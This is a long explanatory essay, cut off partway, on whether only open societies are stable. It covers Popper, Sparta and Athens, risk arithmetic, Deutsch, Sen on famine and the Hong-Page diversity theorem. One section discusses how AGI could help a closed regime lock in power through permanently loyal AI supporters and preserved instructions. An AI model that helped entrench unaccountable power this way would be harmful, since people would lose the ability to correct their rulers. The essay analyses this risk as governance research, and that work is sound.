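# Are Open Societies the Only Stable Social Order? The Argument and What It Implies for Governing Advanced AI

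## What would it mean for open societies to be the only stable kind?

An open society is one whose members can publicly criticise its institutions, rulers and beliefs and can change them peacefully. A closed society protects its rulers or its official beliefs from criticism and suppresses rivals to them. The philosopher Henri Bergson coined the terms in 1932, and Karl Popper made them famous with *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper and many later writers held that open societies cope better with their own mistakes. Some people draw a much bolder conclusion from this, that closed societies cannot last and only open ones are stable in the long run.

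Whether open societies are the only stable kind depends heavily on what "open" and "stable" mean, and on the length of time considered. The answer may also depend on technology, since some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could keep a closed regime in power far longer than any has lasted so far.

### What counts as open

Bergson's open society was close to a religious ideal. It would rest on love of all mankind, and only the example of rare mystics could bring it about. The members of his closed society, as Royer and Matei (2023) recount in *Open Society Unresolved*, a volume of essays on the concept, hold together, care nothing for the rest of humanity and stand ready for attack or defence. Bergson thought that nature had made people for such groups, as it made ants for the ant-heap. No existing country met his standard for an open society, so there is no record of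 how long such societies tend to last.

Popper kept these terms without the mysticism. In his closed society, people live under magical taboos; in an open one, they have learned to be somewhat critical of taboos and to decide for themselves after discussion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes closed societies as having a rigid class hierarchy, conformity to tribal custom and uncritical deference to authority. Real societies fit these descriptions to varying degrees, so they can be compared. Openness in this sense is separate from having open borders. The political theorist Mark Lilla has called "open society" a contradiction in terms because every society is closed to somebody, but Royer and Matei suspect that he has confused open societies with open borders.

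Openness is also distinct from democracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Popper separated them in a 1962 lecture, which China Heritage reprinted in *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025). He described an open society as a form of social life together with the values people cherish in it, such as tolerance and the free pursuit of knowledge, and a democratic state as a set of institutions for protecting that life. Popper granted that the line is not sharp. The distinction still matters here because a majority that does not care for freedom can vote to silence critics, and the country may keep holding elections while becoming less open. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press or civil liberties.

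Openness doesn't mean free markets either. Popper believed that a market economy is more efficient than a planned one, but he would have opposed central planning even if it produced more, because it gives the state too much power. The economist Friedrich Hayek put more weight on spontaneous order. His open society grows without central direction, under abstract rules that apply equally to everyone. Royer and Matei cite Mark Notturno's observation that for Popper a society begins to open when people recognise that they can change the laws, whereas for Hayek changing them is the beginning of the end. Popper and Hayek would therefore disagree about what an open society must keep constant to count as stable.

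Pluralism means the lasting coexistence of groups with different values and independent sources of power. It usually goes with openness, but a ruler whom nobody can remove can still tolerate many creeds. Popper praised the far-reaching religious and philosophical tolerance of Rome under Augustus, whom Romans could not vote out of power.

### Three meanings of "stable"

A political order can be stable in three senses. It can be persistent, keeping its basic form over time. It can be resilient, recovering that form after a shock such as a lost war or a coup. Or it can be peacefully adaptable, which means people can change its rulers and policies without violence or breakdown. An order can have one of these qualities and lack the others, as ancient Sparta did.

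Sparta was a Greek city-state in which a small caste of citizen-soldiers lived off the labour of hereditary serfs. Ober and Weingast note in *The Sparta Game* that its constitution seemed impervious to the regime changes that upset many other Greek cities. It did very well by the test of persistence, but its citizen body was shrinking. Aristotle, in a passage of the *Politics* reproduced in the Ancient History Sourcebook, blamed the property laws, including those on dowries and heiresses. The land could have maintained 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry, but the number of citizens fell below 1,000. By one report Sparta had once had 10,000, and tradition held that its early kings kept numbers up by admitting foreigners. Later Spartans found no such remedy. In 371 BCE the Thebans beat them at Leuctra, and the city, in Aristotle's words, "sank under a single defeat". The Thebans then freed Messenia,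 where many of the serfs lived. Sparta kept its kings but never recovered its old power.

Athens had almost the opposite record, with patchy persistence but good resilience. Its citizens governed themselves for most of the period from about 508 to 322 BCE. Carugati and Ober's *Athens* describes a democracy that broke down, partly through military defeats and an organised opposition, and then recovered.

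If "stable" means peacefully adaptable, then open societies are the only stable kind almost by definition, because the possibility of peaceful change is part of what makes a society open. The claim is empirical only if "stable" means persistent or resilient. Even then, we have to define an open society's basic form. On Popper's view, laws, parties and policies can all change while the order stays the same, as long as political error correction survives, meaning that people can still find and reverse bad policies and remove bad rulers.

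### The strong claim and the weak one

In full, the strong claim runs as follows: every closed order eventually fails, open orders do not, and no mixed form lasts either.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1964), in *Evolutionary Universals in Society*, came close to arguing that only open societies are stable. He counted elective government among a handful of social inventions, along with markets, bureaucracy and general legal systems, that greatly increase a society's capacity to adapt. He thought that governments depend more on consent as societies grow larger and more complex, and that no institution basically different from elective government could secure consent to particular leaders and decisions. He therefore predicted that communist rule would "prove to be unstable" and would either move towards multiparty elections or regress into less effective forms. He argued that the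 Communist Party, which claimed to be educating the people for a new society, would lose its legitimacy if it kept refusing to trust them.

A closed order that regresses can still last, though it has done badly by Parsons's standard. Parsons also conceded that stable democracy is "notoriously difficult to institutionalize", above all because people in power must give it up when they lose an election. Popper was even further from the strong claim. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he held that sweeping historical prophecy is beyond the reach of science. He accepted that democracy will not last for ever, but thought this as irrelevant as the fact that human reason will not last for ever either.

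Even if every closed order fails, it doesn't follow that open ones are stable, since all political orders might fail. Showing that open societies endure requires evidence about open societies, not just a list of fallen dictatorships. The word "order" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a particular regime or a type of rule. Closed rule can persist through a string of short-lived governments if another closed regime replaces each one that falls, as one dynasty succeeds another.

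*Is Development Uniquely Modern* (Ober and Weingast 2013) summarises an influential theory by Douglass North, John Wallis and Weingast. They argue that the usual human condition is a "natural state", in which elites keep the peace by reserving political and economic privileges for themselves. On their theory the natural state is stable, and only a few modern states have left it for an "open access order". If they are right, closed rule is stable as a type, contrary to the strong claim, even if no single closed regime lasts.

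Mixed forms are even harder to rule out. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives the common definition of authoritarianism as a system with limited political pluralism, competition or accountability of the executive. These limits come in degrees, and some rulers keep elections and courts but manipulate them behind a façade of legality. Defending the strong claim would require showing that every such arrangement eventually becomes fully open, becomes fully closed or collapses.

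The claim may also hold only while closed regimes face open rivals. In the 1962 lecture, Popper remarked that a closed society that has to compete with an open one will probably allow its scientists enough freedom to avoid stagnation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A closed order that covered the whole world would face neither pressure, so it could stagnate without losing to a rival.

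The weak claim is that open societies are more robust on average. It is consistent with some closed regimes lasting and some open societies collapsing, and it doesn't imply an end of history. A little arithmetic shows how much the weak and strong claims differ.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If a social order faces the same risk of breakdown, *p*, every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. At a risk of 1% a year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

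| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real risks vary over time, since wars come in clusters and leaders age, so these figures show only orders of magnitude and are not estimates for any actual regime. They still show why the time horizon matters. Someone who watched an order with a yearly risk of 0.1% for a century would probably call it stable, but ten thousand years later it would almost certainly be gone.

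If closed orders break down at 1% a year and open ones at 0.5%, then after a century 61% of the open orders remain, against 37% of the closed, and the weak claim is true. After a millennium, only about 1 in 150 of the open orders is left, so neither kind is stable over that span. For an open society to have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, its annual risk of breakdown must keep falling quickly. An order that starts at 0.1% a year and halves its risk every century has about an 82% chance of never breaking down. Accepting the strong claim requires a reason to think that open societies reduce their risk this way and that closed ones cannot.

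Averages can also mislead here, because over very long periods the most durable regime matters more than the typical one. Imagine a hundred closed regimes, 99 with a 2% risk of ending each year and one with a 0.01% risk. Closed rule looks fragile on average, but after a thousand years the 99 have almost certainly all ended, while the other has about a 90% chance of still standing.

### Why AI raises the stakes

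Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in feasible, including institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They do not claim that such lock-in is likely.

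Past governments have fallen to foreign enemies, succession struggles, technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. Each of these adds to the yearly risk of collapse, and AGI might reduce them all. A ruler today depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power, and any of them may turn against him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. Digital error correction, which uses redundant copies or codes to keep stored information unchanged, could preserve their instructions. It has little in common with political error correction, since a regime could use it to preserve a disastrous policy.

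Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that anyone could rule out value drift (gradual, unintended change in the goals of a person, institution or AI system). Their case is strongest for a dominant institution, meaning a state, company or coalition with uncontested military and economic superiority, because it would have no rivals to fear. If AI cut a closed regime's yearly risk of ending from 1% to one in a million, its chance of lasting a millennium would rise from 1 in 23,000 to 99.9%. Open societies could use similar tools. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

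They also observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will very probably end up in one. If closed regimes always break down eventually, openness can return after each one. But if the world had a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a closed order that never ended, the chance of having avoided this would be 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. Open societies could be better than closed ones at correcting their mistakes in every ordinary year and still disappear through a single irreversible event.

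## What did Popper argue about open and closed societies?

Popper decided to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in March 1938, on the day he heard that Germany had invaded his native Austria. He rejected historical prophecies, including the belief, common among educated people, that some form of totalitarianism was inevitable. His case for the open society begins with a similar doubt about how much rulers can know.

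### From choosing rulers to removing them

Popper thought that Plato had misled political philosophy by making "Who should rule?" its main question. The question invites answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", which nobody can oppose and which settle very little. Popper's argument for replacing it has four steps:

1. All rulers make mistakes, and some are wicked or incompetent.
2. No institution can reliably pick out the good ones in advance.
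3. We should therefore judge political institutions by how well they limit the damage when a bad ruler holds power.
4. Limiting the damage requires checks on rulers in office and a way for the ruled to dismiss them without bloodshed.

The first step requires only a weak assumption. Popper suspected that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but said that his argument didn't depend on this. He gave more support for the second step. He argued that people in authority tend to promote those who obey them and quickly grasp their intentions, and to pass over anyone who doubts them, so they screen out the independent thinkers most likely to notice a mistake. Popper also counted at least nine tyrants among Plato's pupils and associates, a poor record for a teacher of statesmen.

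Every answer to Plato's question, "Who should rule?", can also undermine itself. The wisest man may decide that the majority should rule, and the majority may vote for a tyrant. Democrats whose only principle is majority rule must then oppose the tyrant because he ends majority rule, yet accept him because the majority chose him. Popper avoided this contradiction by basing democracy on a decision to resist tyranny and treating elections as a well-tried safeguard against it.

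Popper also argued that no ruler's power is wholly unchecked, since even the most powerful tyrant has to make concessions to the supporters who keep him in power, including his secret police and hangmen. He thought this was true only as long as one man could not gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. His exception was the world of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that manufactures its citizens, and advanced AI might be another.

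Popper called a government a democracy if the ruled can dismiss it without bloodshed, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which he thought meant "in most cases, not at all". He said his argument did not depend on these labels. He allowed that a benevolent tyrant might choose wiser policies than a democracy, but he still preferred a bad policy that people can work peacefully to change.

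This is an argument for peaceful adaptability. It doesn't show that a society that can adapt peacefully will also persist or recover from shocks, which the physicist David Deutsch later tried to establish.

### Why large plans defeat their own correction

Popper applied the same reasoning to policy. He used "social engineering" to mean designing or altering institutions to serve chosen ends. A Utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for a whole society and then looks for the means to build it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and changes one institution at a time, for example by introducing unemployment insurance or setting up arbitration courts.

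Popper objected to Utopian engineering because a plan to rebuild everything destroys the means of finding out where it has gone wrong. Nobody has experience of redesigning a whole society, so the blueprint will contain many errors. If everything changes at once, it is hard to tell which change produced which result. Popper was not objecting that ideals are unattainable. He pointed out that people had once dismissed as impossible institutions that now exist, such as those that keep the peace within a state.

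Rebuilding a society also hurts many people for a long time. The planners have to ignore many complaints, and in suppressing unreasonable objections they suppress reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator will then struggle to learn whether his measures are working. Powerful interests come to depend on the plan, and the sacrifices already made for it become a reason not to abandon it. If the work outlasts the planners, their successors may want a different society, and the steps already taken may lead away from it.

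Popper's example was Soviet Russia. After "war communism" ended in economic breakdown, Lenin brought back money, markets, income differences and, for a time, some private enterprise. Popper saw this as piecemeal engineering by people who had no theory of it, and who had first caused great suffering by abolishing the things they were now restoring.

Popper argued that people can learn from small experiments such as a new tax or a penal reform, because these operate under normal conditions and affect the whole of society without remaking it. He agreed that socialism in one village shows almost nothing about socialism in a country, which a Utopian could cite as evidence that small experiments teach us little. He also replied to the point that engineers design complicated machines as a whole, saying they can do so only because earlier engineers made many small improvements and many mistakes.

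A "piecemeal" reform can be large. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, stresses that what mattered to Popper was whether people can learn that a measure is failing and then change it. Shearmur also cautions that reforms can break up traditions, which are hard to restore if the reform fails, and he doubts that governments should try to reinvent them. Piecemeal reform makes correction easier, but some steps may not be reversible. A parliament can repeal a law quickly, for example, but the habits that the law displaced may not return.

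### Plato, Athens and Sparta

Popper read Plato's *Republic* as the most brilliant design ever made for a society that allowed no correction. Plato had lived through war and revolution and regarded political change as decay, so he thought the best state would be one that didn't change. The Hedgehog Review (2022) lists the features Popper singled out: a rigid division between rulers and workers, no social mobility, censorship of most culture, and a "Noble Lie" to make the hierarchy seem natural. Education served the same end. Future rulers would not reach the highest philosophical studies until fifty, when, Popper suspected, they would be too old to think independently. He also noted Plato's hope that after a few generations the rulers themselves would believe the Noble Lie, which would leave nobody in the city who knew it was false.

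Popper placed this design in the context of Greek history. He argued that early Greek tribes did not distinguish clearly between their customs and the laws of nature. Population growth, and then seafaring and trade, broke down this way of thinking, because people who deal with other tribes find it harder to see their own customs as necessary. Critical discussion emerged from the upheaval, and he considered it one of the great inventions of the period.

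Athens built its power on trade, a fleet and the walls that linked the city to its harbours. Its oligarchs hated all three because they saw them as supporting democracy, and in the 450s BCE some of them conspired with a Spartan army to stop the walls being built. Sparta tried to preserve tribal life. Popper summed up its policy as keeping out foreign influences and egalitarian ideas, avoiding dependence on trade, refusing to mix with outsiders, dominating its neighbours and not growing too large. He found the same programme in modern totalitarianism, except for the limit on size.

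Popper sympathized with Athens and even with its empire. He argued that the Athenians had an interest in their allies' prosperity, citing their decision in 413 BCE to replace tribute with a 5% duty on seaborne trade. He acknowledged that Athenian democracy rested on slavery. The comparison between Athens and Sparta gives little support to the claim that open societies are more stable, since Sparta won the war between them in 404 BCE.

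Critics have attacked this history on several grounds. Popper later found some of his criticism "more emotional and harsher in tone" than he could wish, which he attributed to writing it during the war. The American Scholar's *The Popper Principle* agrees about the tone but defends Popper's reading of the *Republic*. Popper was also less hostile to Plato than his reputation suggests. He thought Plato was benevolent, sincerely hated tyranny and had correctly diagnosed why his contemporaries were unhappy. Shearmur makes the more damaging criticism that Popper treated Plato mainly as the spokesman of a reactionary class, and so never properly answered Plato's point that some ideas are better than others and that many people may be unable to tell which.

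The second volume covered Hegel and Marx, and its treatment of Hegel was heavily criticized. The philosopher Walter Kaufmann (1959) complained that most of Hegel's opponents knew him only through secondary sources and a few incriminating slogans. He thought Popper had written the first comprehensive, documented statement of the resulting myth about Hegel. If Kaufmann is right, Popper's account of where totalitarian ideas came from is unreliable. Popper's argument about removing rulers would still hold, because it doesn't depend on what Hegel or even Plato meant. Popper himself described many of the book's opinions as personal and said that historical interpretations cannot be tested as rigorously as ordinary hypotheses.

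### The strain of civilisation

Popper thought that intelligent people keep wanting closed societies, even though such societies are bad at noticing their mistakes, because of the "strain of civilisation", the unease people feel when a closed society breaks down. Members of a tribe rarely have to wonder what they ought to do or where they belong, while people in an open society have to decide these things themselves, compete for status and take responsibility for the results. Popper compared this unease to what children feel when their family breaks up, and he thought it troubled even people whom the old order had oppressed.

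Popper argued that modern life also isolates people. He imagined an "abstract society" whose members do all their business alone, by typed letter and telegram, and travel in closed cars. Real societies had moved some way towards this, he thought, while people's social needs had hardly changed. He also saw gains, since people could now choose their relationships instead of inheriting them. In his view, people had to accept the strain in return for more knowledge and cooperation, and consequently better "chances of survival". This is one of the few places where he linked openness directly to a society's survival, and he gave no evidence there for the link.

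The strain makes openness less secure, because if life in an open society itself creates a longing for the tribe, every open society will keep producing recruits for its enemies, especially in times of rapid change. Popper's advice was largely to bear the strain. Critics think this says too little about community, and later communitarian and religious writers developed the complaint into a general case against liberal order. Even Popper's admirers disagree about what he meant. Shearmur thinks he meant that people must put up with an abstract society, whereas the philosopher Ian Jarvie reads the same passage as describing a problem to solve.

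Popper did not think institutions could survive on their own. He compared them to fortresses, which must be well designed and well manned, and he relied on traditions to stop people in power from destroying them. He discussed tradition further in a later essay. However, he did not explain how people who feel isolated and anxious come to care about such traditions.

### Did Popper say that only open societies are stable?

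At the end of the first volume of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper came closest to arguing that only open societies are stable. He wrote that we can never return to the innocence of the closed society, and that "if we wish to remain human, then there is only one way", into the open society. This is a conditional statement about what is worth wanting. In the same passage he said that we *can* return to the beasts, and he warned that those who try to restore the tribe will get the Inquisition, the secret police and "a romanticized gangsterism". He didn't say that such regimes must soon fall, or that openness will replace them.

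Other passages contradict the strong claim outright. Popper wrote that social change was arrested in the Dark Ages, under the influence of Plato's and Aristotle's ideas. He thought that Plato's method of selecting leaders might work quite well for preventing change, though not for anything more ambitious. In a note he allowed that even a large modern society might become "arrested and thereby closed". He was equally cautious about democracy, and said that there is no foolproof method of avoiding tyranny.

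His philosophy of history would also have stopped him from making the claim. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws which allow us to foretell the future of society. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957, he gave several arguments against it. The simplest runs as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
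2. Nobody can predict by rational means what people will discover in the future, since to know a discovery in advance would be to have made it already.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Nobody in 1900, for instance, could have foreseen the politics of nuclear weapons without first discovering nuclear fission. Popper added that historical trends are not laws, because a trend may continue for centuries and then stop when the conditions that sustained it change. Even if many dictatorships in a row had fallen, that would not prove that the next one must fall.

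The University College London text *The Open Society* calls Plato a pessimistic historicist, who expected decay, and Marx an optimistic one. Someone who thinks open societies are bound to win is also an optimistic historicist. Popper believed such prophecies do harm, because people who think the outcome is settled may stop working for it. But he could sound like a prophet himself, as when he wrote that those who begin by suppressing reason "must end" in brutal destruction, though he said his bolder assertions in that chapter were not dogma.

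None of this rules out the weak claim. Popper distinguished prophecy from scientific prediction, which is a claim about what will happen under stated conditions. "Governments that punish critics discover their mistakes later" is such a prediction, and researchers can test it. The American philosopher Sidney Hook worried about people who lose this distinction. In *On Historical Understanding*, which has as its epigraph Popper's remark that "everything is possible in human affairs", he warned that failed predictions were leading some people to distrust any historical generalisation, even one reliable enough to guide action.

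### The paradox of tolerance

If nothing guarantees that an open society will survive, its members have to decide how to treat people who want to end it. In a note to his chapter on leadership, Popper wrote that "unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", because the intolerant will destroy a society that won't defend itself against them.

Popper set strict conditions on suppressing intolerant opinions, though people often quote him as giving a licence to silence them. He held that suppression would be "most unwise" as long as we can counter intolerant philosophies by rational argument and keep them in check by public opinion. But he thought we should claim the *right* to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers may refuse to argue at all. Their leaders may forbid them to listen to argument, calling it deceptive, and teach them to answer it with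 "their fists or pistols".

Later in the note, Popper goes further. He wanted any movement that preaches intolerance to count as outside the law, and incitement to intolerance and persecution to be a crime, like incitement to murder or to the revival of the slave trade. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to leave intolerant philosophies alone while argument and public opinion can contain them. The two positions could be consistent if holding or defending an intolerant view is treated differently from inciting people to act on it, but Popper didn't state that distinction explicitly.

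Popper also didn't say who should judge when the conditions are met. That is a serious gap in a theory that starts from the fallibility of rulers, since a government could declare its critics intolerant and ban them. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), would restrict an intolerant group only when others sincerely and reasonably believe that their security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Germany's constitution leaves the decision to ban a party to the Federal Constitutional Court rather than to the party's electoral rivals, though judges can make mistakes too.

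### How does criticism reach the government?

Popper took as a motto the Athenian leader Pericles' line that only a few people may originate a policy, but all can judge it. Shearmur, who admires the book, thinks it doesn't explain how citizens' judgement comes to shape policy. Voters can dismiss a government, but the winners can't learn from the result which measure failed or why. Popper's theory requires reasoned criticism of policies and the ideas behind them, and Shearmur doubts that the institutions of Western democracies, as they stand, can get this from ordinary citizens. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that social media have made it harder for people with different views to learn from one another.

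Plato's point about expertise applies here, because some limits on policy are hard for non-specialists to see. One of Shearmur's examples is that the effects of past population change may make a popular promise impossible to keep. He proposes a "critical" deference to expert opinion, in which experts would have to explain their claims clearly and answer the public's questions, and anyone could still challenge them with a better argument. He admits that Popper would not have welcomed this.

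Popper wrote that people can judge for themselves whether they are suffering, and that they need no theory of economics to know they have lost their jobs. They can therefore recognize harm without knowing its cause, which is enough for them to remove a government. But they can't tell from this alone whether another government could have done better, or whether the remedy they want would make things worse. To judge that, they depend on a free press, independent researchers and a legislature willing to listen. Popper said much less about how to build these institutions than about why citizens must be able to remove their rulers.

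## Does the freedom to criticise help a society survive?

Popper suggested that openness improves a society's chances of survival, but he didn't argue for it. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and quantum computing pioneer who takes much of his philosophy from Popper, gave an argument for it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). If he is right, societies that can change peacefully should also last longer.

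### Deutsch on static and dynamic societies

Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice, and dynamic if it changes quickly and keeps creating knowledge. His argument that static societies must fail runs roughly as follows:

1. What any society knows is incomplete and partly wrong, so problems that nobody foresaw will keep arising. Some come from outside, such as droughts and invaders, and others are side effects of earlier solutions.
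2. Some of these problems can be solved only with knowledge that nobody has yet.
3. People create new knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses.
4. A static society stays the same by suppressing this activity.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, it will meet a problem that it cannot solve in time.

Deutsch adds that people can solve any problem if they have the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid a solution. But a dynamic society might not find that knowledge in time. *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (Capitalism Magazine, 2026), which applies Deutsch's ideas to history, stresses that progress isn't automatic and lasts only as long as institutions allow criticism. On this argument, a static society is certain to fail, while a dynamic one has only a chance of surviving.

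Deutsch uses the idea of a meme, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for an idea that people copy from one another, to explain how a society of creative people can stay static. According to *Memes (Deutsch)*, a reader's notes on Deutsch's theory, people copy an idea by guessing at what lies behind others' behaviour and testing the guess. Even passing on a tradition unchanged therefore takes creativity, which could just as easily alter it.

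A *rational* meme survives because people examine it and find it true or useful, as farmers might with a better way of storing grain. An *anti-rational* meme survives by disabling people's ability to criticise it, for example by making children ashamed or afraid to question a taboo. Deutsch's 1994 essay *The evolution of culture*, which he later reworked for the book, opens with a former pupil's remark that English public schools exist to leave their pupils with recognisable scars. The distinction is about how an idea spreads, not whether it is true, since parents can enforce a sound rule of hygiene with threats and a false theory can survive honest criticism for a long time.

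Rational memes do well where life changes quickly, because people there keep comparing ideas with alternatives, while anti-rational memes do well where little changes and obedience is a habit. Deutsch therefore thinks a society with many of both is unstable, and he counts the modern West as one, still partway between static and dynamic. If he is right, mixed forms don't last, which the strong claim also requires. But an unstable mixture could become either static or dynamic, and Deutsch doesn't say the West is bound to become dynamic.

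### Can anyone test "eventually fails"?

Deutsch concedes that static societies filled most of history. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and he recognises only one dynamic society that has lasted, the one that grew out of the European Enlightenment some 300 years ago. He thinks ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence made similar beginnings, but both were short-lived.

Static societies that perished were usually replaced by other static societies, which weakens the reply Deutsch could make that particular static societies perished all the time. The record of the one surviving dynamic society is also too short to be strong evidence either way. A society with a 1% risk of breakdown each year has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, and one with a 0.5% risk has about a 22% chance. Three centuries of survival are therefore some evidence against a yearly risk of 1% or more, but not enough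 to show that the risk is near zero.

The word "eventually" makes the argument even harder to test. If a static society has lasted 5,000 years, a defender can say that its fatal problem hasn't arrived yet. No observation could refute the claim, so it fails Popper's own test for a scientific theory. Defenders may also be tempted to call a society static *because* it collapsed, which would make the claim true by definition.

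Genetic evidence casts doubt on one of Deutsch's examples, the collapse of Easter Island. He describes the island as a static society whose people went on carving much the same statues while their forest disappeared and their civilisation collapsed. In 2024, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 past islanders and found no sign of the supposed population collapse in the 1600s. The islanders did cut down their forest, but they seem to have coped with the loss better than Deutsch's account suggests.

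A more modest, testable version of the claim is that open societies notice a problem sooner than closed societies facing the same kind of problem, and suffer less from it. Famine is the best-known test case.

### Sen on famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve because they can't afford food, even when there is enough of it. In such cases, a government can prevent famine fairly cheaply, for example by hiring the poorest people for public works so that they can buy food. The question is why some governments fail to do so.

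Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He gave two reasons. Famines don't kill rulers, so rulers who face no elections or public criticism suffer few consequences for failing to prevent one. A free press also tells the government where people are going hungry.

Sen mainly compared India and China. India's last great famine came in 1943, under British rule. After independence, India had severe crop failures in 1968, 1973, 1979 and 1987, but Sen counted no famine. China did better than India in most years, and its life expectancy was nearly 70 even before the economic reforms of 1979. Yet a 1998 Los Angeles Times article puts the deaths in China's famine of 1958–61 at close to 30 million, ten times the toll of India's 1943 famine. The Chinese famine followed the Great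 Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly, and the government kept much the same policies for three years after they had failed.

India never attempted a Great Leap Forward, so comparing it with China doesn't isolate the effect of a free press during a famine. This may not weaken Sen's argument much, since public opposition is one reason an elected government would struggle to force such a campaign on its farmers. A bigger problem is that famine is rare in rich countries of any kind, and most established democracies are rich. Sen's claim is therefore best tested on poor democracies, and there are fewer of them.

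Some famines may be exceptions to Amartya Sen's claim that no substantial famine has occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) presents the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample. Sen's list of crop failures starts the year after it. Scholars disagree about how many people died in Bihar, and so about whether this was a "substantial" famine or a successful relief effort. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has added Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which had elected governments.

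Sen's claim is also hard to test when it is unclear whether a country counts as a democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe met Sen's conditions, because newspapers would have reported a famine and Mugabe could not have kept power against the voters' wishes. But officials were also harassing journalists and censoring the news. A defender of Sen could have cited the censorship to explain a famine, or the newspapers to explain its absence. Researchers testing the claim should therefore decide which countries are democracies before looking at their famines.

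Sen himself made the most important qualification, that free criticism works much better on errors people can see. He and the economist Jean Drèze estimated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that ordinary poverty and disease killed so many more people in India than in China that about every eight years the extra deaths outnumbered all those from China's famine. A famine is sudden and easy to photograph, so it makes news and loses governments votes. Chronic undernourishment is neither, and Indian voters and newspapers put up with it for decades.

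The evidence on famine supports the weak claim that open societies cope better on average with a certain kind of disaster. It doesn't show that regimes fall when they cope badly. The Chinese Communist Party presided over one of the deadliest famines in history and is still in power.

### Do diverse groups beat groups of the best?

Sen's argument is about bad news reaching rulers who have a reason to act on it. Critics can also contribute better ideas. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, presents a mathematical result that seems to show that many different people will find better ideas than a few outstanding people. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used this result to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people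 approach a problem, not differences of race, sex or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

In their theorem, a problem is a finite set of possible answers, each with a value. A solver is a rule that takes any starting answer and returns one at least as good. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on the value of each answer, no two answers have the same value, and one answer is best.
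- Every solver gets stuck short of the best answer from at least one starting point.
- For every answer except the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- A group works like a relay team. Each member improves the answer as far as possible and passes it on, until nobody can improve it further.

A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, has four answers and three solvers:

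| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | moves to b | stays | moves to b |
| b | 1/2 | stays | moves to c | stays |
| c | 3/4 | moves to d | stays | stays |
| d | 1 | stays | stays | stays |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 scores 3/4 and the other two score 11/16 each. Solver 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at b, and a hundred copies of it would get stuck there too. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, going from a to b to c to d, so they score 1. Solvers 2 and 3 together score 13/16, so Romaniega is mistaken in saying that a group without solver 1 can't outperform it in this example.

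The example also shows how censorship might harm a group. If a ruler silences solver 2, the group's score falls from 1 to 3/4, while silencing solver 3 leaves it unchanged. Solvers 2 and 3 have identical individual scores, so the ruler can't tell from their records which of them the group needs.

The theorem compares a random group of solvers with a group of the best ones, both drawn from a very large pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson explained how it works, and why she thought it worthless, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six kinds of solver, and we pick fifty by throwing a die fifty times. This random group almost certainly includes all six kinds, which together always find the best answer. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, all fifty will be copies of the single best one, which sometimes gets stuck. The random group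 does better only because it includes every kind of solver, while the "best" group amounts to one solver.

Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published. Hong and Page had not ruled out ties, which can leave a group switching back and forth between two equally good answers without making progress. She said the corrected theorem merely restates its assumptions. She also objected to the copies, because ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall of a house, whereas ten people would divide up the work.

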